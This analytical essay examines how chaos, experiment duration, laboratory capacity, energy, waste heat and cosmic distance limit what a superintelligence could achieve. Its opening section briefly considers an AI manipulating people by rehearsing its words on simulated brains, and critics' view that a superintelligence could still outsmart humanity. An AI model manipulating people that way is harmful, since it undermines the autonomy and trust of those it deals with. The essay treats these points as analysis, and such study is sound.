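Heninger's pinball calculation was part of a project on the limits of superintelligence at the research group AI Impacts. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a mind with arbitrarily large computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. Any limit on that mind also applies to every lesser one. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares three games. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers are far better than people at chess, but no one can plan many bounces ahead in pinball, because extra intelligence soon stops helping when success depends on predicting chaos.

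On the same page, AI Impacts argues that chaos limits how accurately anyone could simulate a particular person. Small differences between networks of neurons can grow large in less than a second, so even a very accurate copy of a brain might soon act differently from the original. This would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people by testing its words on a simulation first. But AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable anyway. A salesman can predict that a discount will help without simulating the customer's brain.

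Critics replied that an agent can get what it wants from a system without predicting it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Heninger had noticed this in professional pinball. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the bumpers.

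The critics are right about this, and it greatly weakens any argument that chaos would make an AI weak. But control also requires information. For each independent way that errors in a system can grow by a factor λ per step, a controller needs more than log₂ λ bits of new information per step to keep the system on course. Control theorists call this the data-rate theorem. For the pinball, the threshold is about 2.3 bits per bounce. If errors double every two days, it is only half a bit per day for each way they can grow, but errors in the atmosphere can grow in an enormous number of independent ways.

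The controller also has to act on what it learns, and delay makes this harder. If the ball starts a thousandth of a millimetre off course, a machine could correct it after one bounce by nudging it about five thousandths of a millimetre. After five bounces, the machine would have to move the ball three millimetres. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can influence the weather somewhat, for instance by seeding clouds, but to steer it they would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew.

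Keeping chaos out is sometimes easier than predicting it. A grower with a greenhouse doesn't need to know when it will rain, but has to pay for the glass and heating. Others simplify the system, as city planners do when they try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, partly because stop-and-go traffic is hard to predict. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Such plans usually need reserves. A hospital that can't predict its emergencies can keep some beds empty, but other patients may then have to wait for a bed.

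### Choosing what to measure

An agent with a limited number of measurements must decide how to use them. Suppose it can take a hundred readings of a system in which forecast errors double every two days. If it takes them all on the first day and averages them, random errors shrink by a factor of ten, and the forecast lasts 6.6 days longer than it would with a single reading. If it takes one reading a day, it could keep the system on course for a hundred days, as long as daily readings are enough and it can make the needed corrections. The first plan may be better if the agent needs a forecast and can't influence the system.

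Investigating one question can also tie up instruments needed for another. A telescope following Mercury can't photograph a distant galaxy at the same time, and a sensor that fills a data link leaves no room for another sensor's readings. Many measurements require an experiment, which takes time to run however fast the observer thinks.

According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI would explore only when it expected the new information to bring more reward later, and would stop once it was certain enough. Even with unlimited computing power, it would leave some things unexamined because the answers weren't worth the reward it would have to give up.

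## Experiments, laboratories and the time they take

Some of the facts a mind needs don't exist yet. To find out whether a new drug slows a disease, someone has to give it to patients and wait.

The time needed to get experimental results depends partly on how long each experiment takes and partly on the laboratory's capacity, which includes its incubators, instruments, samples and staff. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes needs 24 rounds of division, or eight hours, to grow into a visible colony of about 17 million cells. Money can buy more capacity, and a thousand incubators can grow a thousand times as many colonies overnight as one can, but each colony still takes eight hours.

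Suppose a project needs N experiments, each of duration d, and the laboratory can run m of them at once. If they come in k rounds, with each round building on the results of the last, the project takes at least

T = max(k·d, N·d/m).

A project of 600 two-week experiments, split into five rounds of 120 that must run one after another, would take 120 weeks with ten benches. With 120 benches it would take ten weeks. A thousand benches would not shorten it further, because each of the five rounds would still take two weeks.

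A better method can sometimes shorten an experiment. To see whether a metal part will crack with use, engineers may load and unload it ten million times. This takes more than two days at 50 cycles per second, but about eight minutes on an ultrasonic machine running at 20,000 cycles per second. However, very fast loading heats the metal and can change the way it cracks, so engineers still need some slow tests to learn when they can trust the fast ones.

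### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Amdahl was writing about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic applies to any job. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

If thinking takes 40 per cent of a ten-year drug programme, and experiments and trials take the rest, making the thinking ten times faster would shorten the programme to 6.4 years. Even if the thinking were instant, the experiments and trials would still take six years, so the whole programme would be only 1.67 times faster.

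Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Designing it faster could have saved a few days at most, because most of the year went on testing and manufacturing. The main trial had 30,000 volunteers and had to continue until enough of them caught the disease to show a difference between the vaccine and a placebo. The final analysis counted 196 cases.

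### What a better thinker could change

Amdahl's formula holds the six years of experiments fixed, but their length depends on which experiments the researchers choose. If the six years consist of three two-year trials, and only the third drug works, a better thinker might test that drug first and finish in two years.

| What changes | Time, if thinking is instant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 years |
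| The team picks the working drug first | 2 years |
| The team tests all three drugs at once | 2 years |
| The team picks the working drug first, and a reliable early sign of success appears after six months | 6 months |

In the last case the programme is 20 times faster than the original ten-year one, far more than the 1.67-fold speedup the formula seemed to allow.

Testing drugs in parallel saves time but needs more capacity. If each drug has the same independent chance q of working, the chance that at least one of n drugs works is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials ends up on the market. At that rate, a team that wants a 90 per cent chance of at least one success must test 22 drugs at once. If better judgement raised each drug's chance to three in ten, seven would be enough. The patients, doctors and hospital beds needed for the other 15 trials could then go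 to research on other diseases.

Early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found in 1989 that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo. Somebody has to wait at least once for the outcome that matters to establish that an early sign is reliable. Old medical records and stored blood samples can help, because those patients' outcomes have already happened, but they contain nothing about drugs that didn't exist when they were collected.

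Simulation could replace some experiments, though chaos limits it in some systems and missing data limits it in many more. According to *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), existing datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, but a model that accurately predicted how cells behave might need billions or even trillions. Data on how cells change after a drug or a genetic edit is especially scarce. Simulated cells may eventually replace many experiments, but researchers must first run many real ones to collect this data. Biohub, a research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan support, is leading an effort to collect it, with partners and about $1.8 billion in money, data, computing and laboratory resources. It hopes to have the first large datasets in about a year and models with strong predictive power within five.

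### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known attempt to estimate how much all this would slow down a very capable AI is an essay by Amodei. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much a little more intelligence would add to the result, which economists would call the marginal returns to intelligence. A laboratory waiting for its mice to age may gain little from more ideas, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots.

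Amodei lists five things that could limit such an AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and customs that a well-behaved AI would respect, and the laws of physics. All but the last may limit it less over time. For instance, an AI could invent a test on cells to replace one on live animals, or improve how clinical trials work.

In the essay, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's formula, faster thinking alone could achieve that only if thinking took up at least 90 per cent of the time this research now takes. Amodei expects the gain to come from changing the experiments. The AI would act as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and directs laboratory work, as well as analysing data.

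The guess rests mainly on an argument about where progress comes from. Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at once.

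Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, even though that rate is no faster. The two views are consistent because some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. If each step in a chain of discoveries needs six months of experiments, ten years allow 20 steps and one year allows two, however many chains run in parallel.

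Clinical trials might seem to rule out even the slower forecast. Amodei replies that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs about

n = 16(σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the drug's average benefit and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. This gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If the benefit is a tenth of the standard deviation, each group needs 1,600 patients. If it is half, 64 are enough. A better drug therefore needs a much smaller trial, which researchers can fill sooner, though each patient still has to take the drug for long enough to benefit. The essay allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well.

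### Objections from both sides

Some people who expect more from AI object that the essay gives bottlenecks too much weight, because they don't see how anyone could be confident that these steps can't be sped up or avoided. There is some historical support for this, since the fatigue test that once took days now takes minutes. The objection shows that nobody knows the minimum time for most projects, but it gives no reason to expect that time to be close to zero, particularly for treatments against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear. Amodei suggests that the most important missing tool for such treatments may be a reliable early measure of how fast a person is ageing.

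Others think the essay expects too much. 虎嗅网's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, argues that AI can shorten the search for targets and molecules but can't skip the approval process or tests on cells, animals and patients. A drug usually takes about ten years to go from early discovery to clinical results. On this view, the scarce assets are laboratories, experience of running trials, and companies' private records, especially of failed experiments. These shortages are mostly bottlenecks that large companies can relieve, and AI might also be able to relieve them.

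Plesa (2026) points out in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that biologists want instruments that are fast, leave the cell alive and measure many things at once, but existing ones manage at most two of the three. To measure 20,000 variables in a white blood cell chasing bacteria, researchers have to kill the cell, so they get one snapshot of a process that depends on constant correction. Buying more of these instruments would only produce more snapshots. But Amodei expects intelligence to help most with work like designing better instruments, so the problem supports his optimism as much as it counts against it.

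Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Today's systems largely fit his description of it in mathematics. There has been far less time for AI to affect biology, so the forecast remains untested.

### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which the AI model GPT-5 ran experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making proteins without living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 per cent.

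The project ran an average of about 6,000 tests per round. Robots made that volume possible, but the six rounds still had to run one after another. This kind of project suits automation because the reactions take hours and a machine can measure the results. If each test had taken a year, the six rounds would have taken six years.

In October 2026 the life-sciences company Danaher announced an autonomous laboratory to design, make and test antibodies, due to open in early 2027. The laboratory might find antibodies up to eight times as fast as traditional methods, though 科技日报 notes that this has yet to be shown. Even then, only one stage of the work would speed up. By Amdahl's formula, if that stage takes a fifth of a project, making it eight times faster shortens the whole project by 17.5 per cent.

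### AI-designed drugs in patients

One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the protein the drug acts on and the molecule itself. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

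The result is encouraging but uncertain. The trial mainly tested safety, and each group had only 17 or 18 patients. By the rule of thumb above, a trial with groups that small can reliably detect only a benefit nearly as large as the standard deviation. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer.

Insilico announced a drug molecule in early 2021, after about 18 months of work, and the first results on how well it worked came in late 2024. Even if those 18 months had been spent entirely on thinking that an AI could do instantly, getting those results would still have taken a little under four years, instead of a little over five. Larger trials normally have to follow before a drug can reach the market.

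Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, planned to start its first human trials by the end of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. Results will take longer, so there is still little evidence on whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often once they reach patients. That success rate matters because each failure can waste years.

### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

A search that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 shows how far thinking can now outpace experiments. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic asked Claude to look through a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and did each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. In 21.5 hours without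 human input, 949 agent sessions used 215.6 million tokens, found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and produced 19 reports for people to read.

One agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats that resembles part of CRISPR. Constantin reports that only a handful of known systems share these features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

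Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. In published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. RNAs that common probably have a use, but nobody knew what it was. The team hadn't yet shown that the enzyme was active, or that it worked on these RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown when the company updated it on 28 October. By then five weeks had passed since the announcement, about 39 times as long as the search had taken.

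Credit for the result is also disputed. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here's why*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the earlier research on these structures to 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in the New York Times, reports that Mestre's team had shared its work with Claude. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

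Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human guidance and earlier knowledge than the company's description implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who was not part of the dispute, said such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

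If Mestre is right, the 21.5 hours leave out some of the thinking behind the result, which took place in Copenhagen over several years. The later steps would be no quicker, because to learn what ART does, researchers have to make the enzyme, test what it acts on, and see what happens to the virus without it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". The history of CRISPR supports this, although much of the 25-year delay there came from failing to see what it could do, which AI might avoid.

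Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026. Although the company can run hundreds of AI agents overnight, it decided that it needed its own laboratory and people to work there. One team would both train Claude in biology and run experiments.

### Robots that learn by practising

If laboratories are too slow, an AI might build better robots, which could then improve themselves. A coding agent can already do something like this in software by rewriting part of its own program, running tests, and keeping the change if the score goes up. It can try many versions at once and undo any that fail.

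Robots have to practise in real time. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of research on self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that every attempt takes robot time, causes wear, and may need a person to put things back in place. They also note that sensors can mistake a failure for a success, which teaches the robot the wrong lesson, and that restoring old software doesn't repair a broken object.

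Early work on robots that taught themselves to grasp used tens of thousands of real attempts. At one attempt a minute, 50,000 attempts would take one robot about five weeks, while a hundred robots could finish in a little over eight hours if what each one learns applies to the others. But Luo and colleagues cite a study in which data that robots collected on their own often brought modest gains that levelled off, and could even make performance worse. A robot might, for example, keep practising grasps it already does well.

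The review distinguishes a robot that gets better at a task from one that gets better at improving itself. It finds evidence that robots can improve their behaviour, that earlier practice can make later learning easier, and that systems can improve a robot's learning procedure. In one project, coding agents modified the training software after seeing the results of robot experiments. But none of the physical studies has isolated a gain from recursion, in which a system that has become better at improving itself uses that ability to make its next improvement. Luo and colleagues propose an experiment with two rounds of improvement to test for this. Each further round would need new physical trials, so even a successful loop would have a minimum time per cycle. Practice in simulation could shorten the cycle if the simulator models contact, friction and wear accurately.

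### Which fields wait for thought

AI has advanced fastest in fields where answers are quick to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check candidate solutions at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast.

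The table gives a rough classification on this basis. The times are typical values and vary widely within each field.

| Field | Time for one decisive test | What mainly holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Seconds to hours | Thought and computing |
| Searching existing DNA data | Hours | Thought, until a candidate needs laboratory tests |
| Protein and chemical design | Hours to weeks | Laboratory capacity and the number of rounds |
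| Particle physics beyond current theory | Years, if it needs a new accelerator | Data |
| New drugs | Months to years | Trials in patients |
| Slowing human ageing | Decades, without a reliable early measure | The duration of the experiment |

A field can move down this list as AI improves. A laboratory may have time to test every good idea while ideas are scarce, but its backlog grows once AI makes them plentiful. There are already signs of this. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in Britain and the United States. They said AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are the researchers' own impressions, and the backlog may include many weak ideas that don't need testing.

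More laboratories would shorten the queue of ideas waiting to be tested, and better judgement would remove some of the weak ones. But as long as promising ideas arrive faster than anyone can test them, some will have to wait, and the order matters more when each test takes years. A ranking can also miss things. Claude's agents scored thousands of possible partner proteins, but they found ART because one of them examined something odd in the nearby DNA.

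## How far the supply of energy and machines can grow

An AI that runs short of laboratories, chips or power plants could build more. People are already building them on a very large scale, and a superintelligence would presumably do it faster. The amount it could add would depend on the energy and materials available and on how long the machines take to build.

### The build-out in late 2026

The largest AI data centre running in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and about four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

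Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the middle of 2028. The biggest project Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts by then, so the record will grow more slowly unless somebody starts a larger project very soon.

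The largest technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expected this to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and investors.

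The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which would be around 3 per cent of world demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centres would triple, growing by about 25 per cent a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. More efficient chips explain part of the gap. The IEA says shortages have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely, though it sees a chance of higher demand after 2030. It expects high-bandwidth memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and some American developers plan to build their own gas power stations rather than wait for a grid connection. To supply a site reliably, they need 30 to 70 per cent more generating equipment than its demand alone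 would require. Money and time can relieve all these bottlenecks.

### How much growth is left

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far effective compute could grow before physics stops it. They added up orders of magnitude from four sources.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
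| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | 9 | 33 |

Software contributes the most and is the least certain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP by their estimate. Writing in February 2025, they assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, so the brain would be five orders of magnitude more efficient. Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than the brain's, might add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The total for software is then 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle, which puts the grand total between 29 and 37. The five-order gap is also doubtful, because training a leading model in 2026 took closer to 10^26 FLOP by Ostrovsky's figure. If such a model counts as a person's equal, the gap is two orders of magnitude and the middle estimate for software drops to 10.

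The figure for chips assumes that they approach Landauer's limit without reversible computing. For energy, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and could grow to use a hundred times that share. Solar power on Earth could then raise the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold, and solar power in space could raise it a further billionfold. By mid-2026 AI was using tens of gigawatts, closer to 1 per cent of the world's electricity, so part of the hundredfold increase has already happened.

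They call the work a rough research note, and it leaves out regulation and every other human obstacle. It is best read as an argument that there is enormous room for growth, because it is too rough to reliably distinguish 33 orders of magnitude from 30.

### Factories that build factories

More factories would be of little use today without more workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. That would change if AI could run robots well enough to do every job in industry. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that American industry, if fully automated, could double its output about once a year, even with no other new technology.

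The calculation uses government tables that record what each of some 400 industries buys from the others. A made-up economy with a single product, machines, shows how it works. Suppose a fraction a of each year's output goes on materials and energy, a fraction d replaces machines that wear out, and every unit of yearly output requires b units of machines. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at a yearly rate of

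g = (1 − a − d)/b.

With a = 0.4, d = 0.1 and b = 0.8, g is 0.625, and output doubles in (ln 2)/g, or 1.1 years. Binder's model does this calculation for all the industries together and finds the mix that grows fastest.

The first part of Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds, one at a time, the factors that slow growth. Its results assume that factories run day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

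| What the model includes | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computing to replace workers | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Delays in delivering equipment and putting up buildings | 14 months |
| Some output going to people instead of new factories | 26 months |

Robots hardly slow growth because they are cheap for the work they do. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks.

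The table describes an economy made up largely of steelworks, machine shops and building sites. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers, and physical goods would become more expensive. A machine tool that makes parts for robots can't make parts for hospital beds at the same time, so an economy growing this fast still has to decide how much other production to put off.

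All of this assumes full automation. Binder argues that if one task in 20 always needs people, workers released from the other 19 can do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. That is a fair point about the long run, though an accountant may take years to retrain as an electrician. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and reports no decisive evidence of it at present.

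### How fast energy can pay for more energy

Better production methods would shorten the doubling time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* puts it at four to eight months if factories drop features needed only for human workers, build cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and make similar changes.

A solar panel must produce as much energy as its manufacture used before it can supply the energy to make another panel. If that takes P years, the energy supply can't grow faster than 1/P per year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates that P would be about 1.6 years in an all-electric economy running on today's solar farms, counting all the supporting equipment. The limit is then 0.64 per year, far lower than for any other industry.

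Much of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years of weather. Binder sketches a panel that lasts one year and uses far less material. A system of these panels, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. When the factories that make it and the delays in building them are counted, the system could double in size about every 16 days. Nobody has built anything like this, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. Binder also thinks that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

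People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts). Panels of this kind on all the Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Growing from 18 to 6,000 takes between eight and nine doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, though seawater holds more iodine and other designs might do without caesium. Tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts. Covering all the land would supply about 1,700 times the world's present electricity, so the 3,000-fold increase in the Forethought estimate would need panels at sea as well.

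### The heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), works out how warm the surface must be for the heat going out to equal the heat coming in. Written per square metre of the Earth's surface, the formula is

T = [(S + P)/σ]^(1/4) + 33,

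where T is the temperature in kelvin, S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs (about 240 watts), P is the heat from human energy use, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The 33 is a simple allowance for the greenhouse effect.

At present P is about 0.035 watts, which is negligible. Raising the temperature by one degree takes about 3.8 watts, or roughly a hundred times today's energy use. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than seven years. Even if energy use grew by only 2.3 per cent a year, close to the historical rate, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this calculation to show that such growth can't continue, not as a forecast. Balbi and Lingam, in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), likewise find that lasting exponential growth would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable, probably within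 about a thousand years.

Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* explains that it still adds some, because panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. This extra heat can't exceed the sunlight the Earth now reflects, about 29 per cent of what arrives. By Murphy's formula, a planet that reflected nothing would be 23 degrees warmer. Panels on the ground would add much less than that, because clouds reflect a lot of light before it reaches them.

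Computers in space could radiate their heat without warming the Earth. They would have to use their energy in space too, because power beamed to the surface would end up as heat there. The last nine of Forethought's 33 orders of magnitude are therefore available only to machines that work away from the planet.

### When software gets ahead of buildings

Better software can spread in hours, while a data centre takes a year or two to build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens when software improves faster than data centres can be built. An AI of a given capability needs a certain amount of computing, and nobody can run it until the world's infrastructure supplies that much. Burtsev defines "physical headroom" as the computing available divided by the computing needed, at the moment when software progress alone would have reached AGI.

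In the main example, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing as AGI, and software would take about 12 years to advance from AGI to superintelligence. Computing capacity grows by roughly 28 per cent a year. Headroom is the capacity available when the AGI software is ready, divided by the capacity AGI needs. If headroom is 8, there is enough capacity throughout. If it is 2, AGI arrives on time but superintelligence is nearly four years late. If it is 0.75, AGI is about a year late and superintelligence nearly eight.

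Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have lately, a headroom of 2 would be ample for software that takes 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. But in Burtsev's fastest scenario, software gets there in less than six months. With the same headroom and growth rate, the hundredfold increase in computing would take more than four years. If superintelligence needed only ten times the computing, the wait would still be nearly two years. A real developer could shorten the wait by taking chips from other work, leaving less computing for that work, but Burtsev's model doesn't allow this.

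### How long a large stock lasts

If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would use up 33 orders of magnitude in 33 years. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the limit is very rough, but at this rate errors in it make little difference to when growth must end. Doubling the limit, for example with a second Sun, would allow less than four more months of growth. If the limit were a thousand times higher than they estimate, growth could continue for another three years.

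Growth would slow well before then. Genewein and colleagues expect it to follow an S-shaped curve, as growth in a finite system usually does. Once software and chips are near their limits, more computing requires more energy and more machines. The 14 orders of magnitude that come from energy would take about 47 years at one doubling a year.

Slower growth reaches the same limits later. At 2.3 per cent a year, energy use grows tenfold each century. Murphy calculates that it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's entire output in about 1,300. It would match the combined output of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that. This is impossible, because even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

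Beyond the Sun, travel time limits how quickly a civilisation can reach new sources of energy. If it spreads in all directions at nearly the speed of light, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time, so doubling the travel time gives it at most about eight times as many stars. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year needs eight times as much energy every 90 years. Any steady percentage growth in energy use, however small, would eventually exceed what this expansion could supply.

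### The part of the universe within reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the region that anyone starting from here could still affect extends about 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. We can observe galaxies out to about 46 billion light years because their light left long ago. Less than a twentieth of the observable region by volume is therefore within reach.

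Some 20 billion galaxies lie inside the boundary. In principle they could supply about 21 orders of magnitude more energy than the Sun, though collecting it would take billions of years. Measured in present distances, the boundary's radius shrinks by one light year every year, which removes about one part in 5.5 billion of the volume, or a few galaxies. In roughly 150 billion years, only the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours will remain within reach. Ships slower than light would always reach less.

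These figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it does, no engine can overcome the limit.

### Waiting for a colder universe

If a civilisation can't get more energy, it might get more computing out of the energy it has. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, and empty space is cooling. Faint radiation left over from the early universe now keeps it at 2.7 kelvin, and the expansion of the universe will eventually cool it to around 10^-30 kelvin.

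Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković (2017) built a proposal on this in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*. The energy needed to erase one bit at today's background temperature could erase about 10^30 bits at the final one. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore gather its resources, shut down for more than a trillion years, and compute once the universe was colder. They suggested that this could be why we see no aliens. The gain of 30 orders of magnitude would be almost as large as everything in the Forethought estimate put together.

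The economist Robin Hanson, the physicist Jess Riedel and Charles Bennett, who devised the reversible method of computing, disputed this proposal in a comment published in 2019. The proposal assumes that a computer must get rid of its entropy by radiating heat into space. But today's universe contains many systems that are far from their maximum entropy, and any of them can take the entropy instead. Each bit by which such a system falls short of its maximum allows one bit to be erased, now or later.

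A single gas molecule shut in the left half of a box shows why the cold doesn't help. If the molecule pushes a piston until it can move through the whole box, it does at most kT ln 2 of work. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2. At a millionth of the temperature, both limits are a millionth as large, so one molecule still provides enough work to erase at most one bit.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept that heating the sky may be the only way left in the very distant future, when everything else has run down. Until then, the rate stays at one bit for one bit, so a civilisation gains nothing by leaving those stores untouched. Waiting can also waste energy, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light.

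## Bounded rationality and the cost of thinking

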